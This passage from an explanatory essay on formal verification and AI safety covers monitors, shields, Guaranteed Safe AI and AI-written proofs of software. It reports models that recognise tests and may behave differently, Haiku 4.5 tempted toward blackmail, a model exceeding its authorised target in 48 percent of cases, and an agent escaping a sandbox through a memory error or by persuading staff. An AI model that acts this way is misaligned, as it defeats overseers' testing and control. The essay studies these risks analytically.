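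When the assumptions failed, the system stayed safe only 18 percent of the time for the car and 6 percent for the underwater vehicle. But the monitors are less reliable because they have to infer from noisy readings whether the assumptions hold. Given one safe case and one unsafe case, the combined monitor assigned higher confidence to the safe one 78 percent of the time for the car and 82 percent for the underwater vehicle, which was better than either monitor achieved alone.

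A monitor that ranks about one pair in five incorrectly is useful as an early warning, which is how Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using it. It could trigger a switch to a simpler backup controller or a request for human help. It cannot restore the guarantee, and it covers only the assumptions that the engineers wrote down.

### Requirements missing from the specification

Engineers can also leave a requirement out of the specification. If a valve opening of 0.9 is safe for cold gas but too wide for hot gas, the tank may burst despite a correct proof that the valve never exceeds 0.9. Similarly, Qin and colleagues point out that their definition of determinism requires only that equal requests get equal results. A server that always returned the same nonsense, or never answered, would satisfy it.

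Sometimes engineers know what they want but have no way to write it down. According to Ladner and colleagues, the first version of the competition's specification language could not express properties that involve running the same network more than once. For example, it could not express the rule that a higher pressure reading must never lead to a smaller valve opening, because that rule compares the outputs for two readings. The developers of version 2.0 set out to fix this.

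A computer can check whether a set of requirements is contradictory, or produce examples of behaviour the specification allows. But a person has to decide whether any of those examples should have been forbidden.

### Models that recognise tests

Test results predict how a model will behave in use only if it behaves the same way in both settings. Language models sometimes remark that a scenario looks like a test, and may act differently as a result. Fortune (2025) reported such behaviour in about 13 percent of transcripts from an automated assessment of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic still considered the model safe, but called for more realistic tests. In October 2025 it withheld the full results of tests that tempted Claude Haiku 4.5 to commit blackmail and other crimes. Anthropic explained that the model often recognised these scenarios as tests, so the company did not trust the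 results to represent behaviour in real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025).

The figures for later models are hard to interpret because the rate at which a model mentions being tested may change without a change in its awareness of tests. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested in 16 percent of samples, compared with 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo cautioned that the newer model might be less aware of tests or might only show its awareness less. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of findings about Claude Mythos Preview, reports an increase of about 30 percent in such remarks over Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributes this increase more to additional refusals and their different wording than to a large change in how the model reasons about tests.

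To see how recognition weakens a statistical bound, suppose that a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test and misbehaves at a rate $r$ otherwise. If it recognises a share $s$ of the tests, only the remaining $(1-s)n$ out of $n$ tests provide evidence about $r$. The usual 95 percent bound after $n$ clean tests, $3/n$, becomes

$$r \le \frac{3}{(1-s)\,n}.$$

For 10,000 clean tests, the bound rises from 0.03 percent to 0.05 percent if the model recognises 43 percent of them as tests, and to 0.3 percent if it recognises 90 percent. If it recognises all of them, there is no bound. Testers could easily compensate by running more tests if they knew the share recognised, $s$, but they only see the cases in which the model mentions its suspicion.

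Models also recognise tests most often in strange or extreme scenarios, where testers look for the worst failures. A model might recognise only a tenth of all tests but every test about blackmail. Passing the blackmail tests a million times would then be no evidence of how it would act when it had a real opportunity for blackmail.

The same problem affects good results for newer models. OpenAI tested whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it was authorised to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. This is a large improvement on that test, but it puts a limit on the failure rate in deployment only if real tasks resemble the test and the model behaves the same way in both. A September 2026 update to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures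 doesn't establish reliability across settings, and that readers should also consider the findings on test awareness. In its assessment of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low, after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

A model can distinguish tests from real use only if something about them differs. If testers drew whole situations at random from real use and reproduced them exactly, the model could not tell them apart, and the ordinary sampling bound would hold. This could work for everyday requests. But real opportunities for serious harm are rare, so testers have to invent them, and an invented company or an implausible email may be enough for the model to recognise the test. A proof that covered every input would apply to tests and real use alike, but current verifiers cannot produce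 one for a large language model.

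## Guarantees for systems built around a learned model

Engineers can sometimes guarantee that a machine is safe without proving anything about the network that controls it. The network proposes each action, and a small program called a safety filter or shield replaces dangerous proposals with safe actions. The proof covers the filter and the machine's physics, and it has to hold whatever the network proposes. Unlike the systems that supply a proof with each answer, the network doesn't have to supply one with each proposal.

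### A rule that always leaves room to stop

Suppose a neural network drives a car at $v$ metres per second towards a stationary obstacle $d$ metres away. The car's brakes can slow it by at least $b$ metres per second every second, so it can stop within $v^2/(2b)$ metres. The network chooses a new acceleration every $T$ seconds, and the engine can deliver an acceleration of at most $A$.

Before passing a choice on, the filter assumes that the car will accelerate at $A$ until the next decision, and checks whether it could still stop in time:

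$$d \;\ge\; vT + \tfrac{1}{2}AT^2 + \frac{(v+AT)^2}{2b}.$$

The first two terms are the distance the car covers before the next decision. The third is its stopping distance from the speed it has reached by then. If the inequality holds, the filter allows the network's chosen action; otherwise it applies the brakes.

A car that starts with enough room to stop, meaning $d \ge v^2/(2b)$, will then never hit the obstacle. To prove this, it is enough to show that each interval preserves that room:

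- **The filter passes the proposal on.** After the interval, at least $(v+AT)^2/(2b)$ metres remain, and the car's speed is at most $v+AT$, so it can still stop.
- **The filter brakes.** Every metre the car travels shortens its stopping distance by at least a metre, so if it had enough room before, it still does.

The proof, like the one for the sorting routine, relies on a property that every step preserves. Its only assumption about the network is that the engine limits the network's choices to $A$, so the proof holds for any weights and any number of parameters. The check takes about a dozen arithmetic operations.

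*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) describes a logic for proofs of this kind. The formula $P \to [\alpha]Q$ means that if $P$ is true at the start, $Q$ is true after every run of $\alpha$. Here $\alpha$ can mix a computer's decisions with continuous motion. Its description may leave choices open, so "accelerate or brake" can stand for any driver, including a learned one. Engineers have used KeYmaera X, a program based on this logic, to verify ground robots, railway systems and ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. Fulton and Platzer also put systems that learn by trial and error inside a verified filter.

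Writing a claim in this logic forces engineers to spell out what they assume. Platzer's example is the seemingly obvious claim that a bouncing ball that starts at height $H$ never rises above $H$. This is false unless the ball starts at rest, because a ball thrown hard at the floor can bounce higher than $H$.

### What the stopping rule assumes

The stopping rule is only as good as its numbers. For a car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the distance at which the filter must intervene grows with each imperfection it allows for:

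| Assumption added | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| Brakes act at once and slow the car by 5 m/s every second | 40.0 m |
| Decisions come every 0.1 s, and the car may gain 2 m/s every second in between | 42.8 m |
| Brakes take another 0.3 s to respond | 51.4 m |
| Sensors may overstate the distance by 1 m and understate the speed by 0.5 m/s | 54.7 m |
| On a wet road, brakes slow the car by only 3 m/s every second | 85.0 m |

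Suppose the engineers stopped at the third row and the road is wet. A car that only just meets their condition could speed up to 20.8 metres per second before the brakes respond, and would then hit the obstacle at about 47 km/h. The proof would still be correct, because it does not cover wet roads.

Engineers can measure braking force and reaction time on a test track, but the assumption that the obstacle stands still is harder to guarantee. If a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead of a car travelling faster than about 27 km/h, no filter can stop the car in time, even on a dry road with perfect sensors. To rule this out, the car would have to stay below that speed wherever someone might step out at that distance.

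The filter also needs a measurement of the distance $d$. If a neural network finds obstacles in a camera image and misses a parked lorry, the filter receives no obstacle, and an allowance of one metre for sensor error is useless. The proof then depends again on a learned component working correctly. Radar can measure distance without a neural network, but it may not distinguish harmless objects, such as a floating plastic bag, from dangerous ones, and braking for every harmless object is itself hazardous.

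Monitors can check the model against the machine's behaviour, as they check other assumptions of a proof. Platzer describes ModelPlex, a method that derives such monitors automatically, with a proof that they are correct. In the example, a tenth of a second of braking should reduce the car's speed by 0.5 metres per second. If the speed falls by only 0.3, the model's braking force is wrong. But the monitor can detect this only after the car has started braking, when it may already be too close to stop.

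### Safe but useless filters

A filter that keeps the brakes on permanently would satisfy any rule against collisions. Gopinath (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, therefore asks for two bounds on a system's behaviour:

$$L_{\min} \subseteq L_{\text{system}} \subseteq L_{\max}.$$

$L_{\max}$ contains everything the system is allowed to do, and $L_{\min}$ everything it must be able to do. A proof about collisions shows only that the system stays within $L_{\max}$. If $L_{\min}$ includes parking close to a wall, the cautious filter in the last row of the table does not allow everything in $L_{\min}$, because it blocks any move forward, even from a standstill, unless the sensor shows at least 1.6 metres of free space. A more refined filter could use the acceleration the network proposes instead of the maximum, and allow the car to creep forward.

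If a machine has no simple formula like the stopping distance but has a finite number of states, a computer can build the shield by working backwards. It marks every harmful state, then marks any state where every available action could lead to a marked state, and repeats the second step until it finds no more. The shield then blocks any action that could lead to a marked state.

This calculation can also take exponential time. A machine described by ten quantities with 100 possible values each has $10^{20}$ states. The time depends on the model of the machine and its surroundings, which engineers can simplify as long as they err on the side of caution. Unlike the time needed to verify the network, it doesn't grow with the network's size.

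### Learned components in aircraft

Aircraft makers must already meet demanding standards for hand-written software. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) uses their practice as the standard for verifying machine learning, and focuses on abstract interpretation, which computes a set containing every possible run of a program. The interval bounds that network verifiers use are a simple case of this. The review notes that established methods were limited to software without learned parts.

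Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, developers trace code to the requirements it implements. They can't apply this process directly to a neural network, because its individual weights have no requirements of their own. In 2023 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace published a joint study of how formal methods might make up for this. Its example was a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical part will last. Engineers can write numerical requirements for such a network, for instance that slight sensor noise must not change the estimate by much.

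EASA's 2024 guidance covers machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. In early 2025, the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE were still drafting ARP6983/ED-324, a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) set out a research agenda for connecting machine learning with safety engineering, which suggests that the United States had no settled method either.

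A filter could let an aircraft maker avoid part of this problem, because the filter can be ordinary code that meets the existing standard. The maker would still have to show that the filter's sensors and aircraft model are accurate enough.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose extending this way of working to AI in general, including systems more capable than people. A guaranteed safe system, in their definition, comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three components:

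- **A safety specification** describes mathematically which effects on the world are acceptable.
- **A world model** describes how the system's actions affect the world, including what the modellers are unsure about.
- **A verifier** produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

In the braking example, the specification is that the car never reaches the obstacle, the world model is the equations of motion with their limits on braking and delay, and the certificate is the two-case proof. Without a world model, a verifier can only make claims about outputs, such as "the brakes engage", and not about the outcomes people usually care about, such as "nobody gets hurt".

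Besides an absolute guarantee, Dalrymple and colleagues accept a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, or even an estimate of such a bound that becomes exact as the computation continues. Their definition covers an AI agent together with the hardware and software around it, so a filter outside the network can provide much of the guarantee.

They argue that tests alone cannot provide enough confidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. They also compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4 percent per decade.

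If a self-driving car completes a million miles without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below three per million miles. Dalrymple and colleagues use this example to illustrate testing, but they are slightly too generous in writing that the rate is probably below one per million miles. They also point out that such a bound could stop holding if human drivers became more aggressive around automated cars.

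Redundant components can lower a bound on the failure rate much faster than testing can. If a camera and a radar each miss one obstacle in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both miss the same obstacle one time in a million. Heavy rain that affects both would break the independence, and they could then miss the same obstacle as often as one time in 1,000.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

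In *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Dickson objects that proofs apply to symbols, while the dangers are physical and social. Engineers formally verified software for the landing of NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars, but their guarantee covered only errors in the code, not a faulty transistor or the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for about 20 percent of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect code would leave about 80 percent of the risk.

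Living things are harder to model than a landing. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro suggested requiring proof that the products of DNA-making machines are safe. Dickson replies that a complete proof would require simulating a human body over years of life, whereas one of the most advanced simulations in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. Modelling disinformation would require predicting what readers will do with a chatbot's answer. Even a perfect model would need accurate data about the current state of the world.

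Defenders of the approach answer that it doesn't require a perfect model. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for one that is cautious where it is uncertain. In the braking example, the filter doesn't need to predict the tyres' exact grip if it has a lower limit for it. Engineers have also long built reliable bridges with approximate models. A formal proof that a design follows the rules would let anyone check the design without trusting the engineer.

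Another reply is that the guarantee in Dickson's example is stronger than necessary. A DNA machine might only need a proof that it cannot make any pathogen on a given list, which requires comparing sequences rather than simulating bodies. Such a proof is much more achievable but guarantees much less, because a dangerous new virus would not be on the list.

Omohundro, replying to Dickson, argued that engineers should design systems so that their safety can be formally verified, rather than try to verify whatever they have built. This approach suits a car, whose makers can choose its sensors, brakes and top speed. It doesn't help with a chatbot that talks to millions of people, because engineers can't design the people who read its output.

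Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supports formal methods as one part of a larger effort but thinks that enthusiasts promise too much. Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used program for testing software, and makes three arguments:

1. Even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far larger than any network that verifiers can usefully handle, and proofs that treat its numbers as exact are irrelevant to the real model.
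2. A world model and a specification do not remove the difficulty. Someone still has to show that the world model matches reality, and might do better to study the threats directly.
3. AI that writes verified software is useful, but it is no substitute for making capable AI safe. Ordinary software will not match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. And if developers release AI only as a tool that answers questions, a user can turn it into an agent by asking it in a loop what to do next.

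The competition results support the first argument, since the verifiers struggled with transformers about 100,000 times smaller than a typical small language model. But that argument applies only to proofs about weights, so it doesn't apply to a filter. The second argument is correct that the problem moves, but moving it can be useful. Testers can measure how fast a car slows down on wet asphalt, but no comparable measurement would establish that a network with a billion weights always brakes in time. However, when the specification is about manipulation or harm to society, the new problem may be no easier than the old one.

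The third argument is the most important for general-purpose AI. A filter needs a short list of ways the system can act and a rule that recognises the dangerous actions. A car acts through its engine, brakes and steering, whereas a language model acts through text, and the same text can be harmless to one reader and dangerous to another.

### From modelling the world to securing software

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked when the proposal appeared, funds a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the programme aims to use large numbers of AI agents to model and verify critical digital and physical systems. Some teams are developing formal languages for world models, specifications and certificates. An Oxford project on certifying AI agents is active, while one on verifying neural networks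 has closed.

Since 2026 the programme has also funded cybersecurity work. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that funded teams must build security-critical software that is ready for real use, provide machine-checked proofs of its main properties, and rely on AI to attempt more than they otherwise could. According to the call, "speed from AI does not require trust in AI", because a proof checker examines the result.

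One of the projects, Keystone, is building verified software for running language models on servers. Such software handles requests from many customers on the same graphics processor, so an error could expose one customer's data to another or let an attacker shut down the service. A proof could rule out both failures for every possible request, but it would not limit what the model writes.

### What Claude proved about 123 libraries

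Until recently, few organisations could afford proofs about ordinary software. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating system core. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. In *Prediction* (December 2025), Kleppmann expected AI to make such proofs more affordable. Language models often make things up, but a proof checker rejects invalid proofs, and the model can then try again.

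Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported in October that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by fuzzing, which means feeding it enormous numbers of partly random inputs. Each test is a small program that passes its input to part of a library, and a crash indicates a bug.

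A fuzz test can show only that a program did not crash on the inputs tried. Claude turned these tests into specifications requiring that the program never crash on any input below a fixed size. *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports proofs for 239 such tests, covering every input under 64 megabytes. The proofs establish that the program exits normally on each of these inputs, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

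More than $10^{150{,}000{,}000}$ inputs fit within that size, so nobody could try them all. The proofs rely on the structure of the code instead. Suppose a loop copies bytes from a file into a 1,000-byte buffer, and checks before each copy that the buffer holds fewer than 1,000 bytes. We can prove that the loop never writes outside the buffer, however long the file is, by reasoning about a single pass.

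OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total length of the proofs at about 180 million lines, written for the proof checker Rocq. A typical program has 18,000 machine instructions and a proof of 600,000 lines, or about 33 lines per instruction. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in the widely used library libexpat that let certain inputs cause writes past the end of a memory area. In such cases the proof covers only the repaired code, not old versions still in use.

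The guarantees have limits of other kinds too:

- They apply to the test programs, so they don't cover parts of a library that no test reaches.
- A library that gives a wrong answer without crashing satisfies them. Claude proved more in a few cases, for example that the Linux kernel's version of the compression software zlib follows its published standard.
- The programs run one thread at a time, on a mathematical model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor. If the model is wrong or the processor is faulty, a program may still crash.

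Claude worked on compiled code, so the proofs don't depend on the compiler that produced it. But the same library compiled for another kind of processor is a different program and needs its own proof. Most personal computers and many servers use x86 processors, whose instructions are harder to model. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof covering a complete Linux program on x86. AI models wrote the proof with guidance from human experts, and the two security firms believe it is the first of its kind to be published.

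### Why cheaper proofs don't make networks easy to verify

AI has reduced the labour of finding proofs, which was the main obstacle to verifying written code. For neural networks, the obstacle may be the length of the proof, because unless NP equals coNP, some safe networks have no short proof of safety.

AI may still find better methods for verifying the networks that training produces, which could have shorter proofs than worst-case networks. It has already helped to write verifiers, such as Vibecheck in the 2026 competition. But the fuzz tests supplied ready-made specifications, such as "the program does not crash", which has a precise meaning for every program. A model like Claude has no counterpart to these tests, because "the answer is harmless" has no precise meaning.

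When a proof about a program fails because of a bug, Claude can rewrite the faulty lines and leave the rest alone. But a developer who finds a counterexample in a network usually has to retrain it, which can change its behaviour on many other inputs and invalidate earlier proofs about it.

People who work on verified software say that the main difficulty has shifted to deciding what to prove. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how Claude Opus 5.5 formalised part of Anthropic's software and produced 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They consider the bugs real and the method valuable, but note that such a run doesn't establish that the code is correct, since a proof covers only its model and specification. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, agrees that AI has made formal verification mainstream, but observes that verified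 systems still have bugs.

Verified software can nevertheless make a learned model safer in the same way as the stopping rule does. Suppose an AI agent works inside a sandbox, a program that restricts which files and networks it can reach. If the sandbox contains a memory error, a capable agent might exploit it to escape. A proof that no such error exists rules out this kind of escape whatever the agent tries, and the effort needed for the proof doesn't depend on the size of the agent's network. The proof doesn't prevent the agent from persuading an employee to copy a file for it. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* makes a similar point about security in general, that a defence still has holes even when one part of it is solid.

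### What experts think is worth verifying

In June 2026 Sarma, Steratore, Bhatt and Irving published a survey of formal-methods experts for RAND. According to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), they wanted to know whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure that AI runs on. The survey is therefore about the software around a model, where proofs have advanced most, and a favourable answer would not imply that anyone can verify the model itself.

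*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, ranks the formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. Its main reasons for pursuing verification are that agents may attack the systems they run on, that people cannot watch everything agents do, and that a proof can remove a whole class of weaknesses at once. It also predicts that AI coding agents will make such proofs practical.

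Ratings like these are useful for deciding what to fund, but they are weak evidence about what is possible. Experts in formal methods know the tools well but may overrate them, since people tend to enter a field because they believe in it. They may also know less about which attacks matter most to an AI company. Their views on feasibility can quickly become outdated. For example, anyone who used the 20 person-years spent on seL4 to estimate the effort of proofs in June 2026 would have had reason to reconsider in October.
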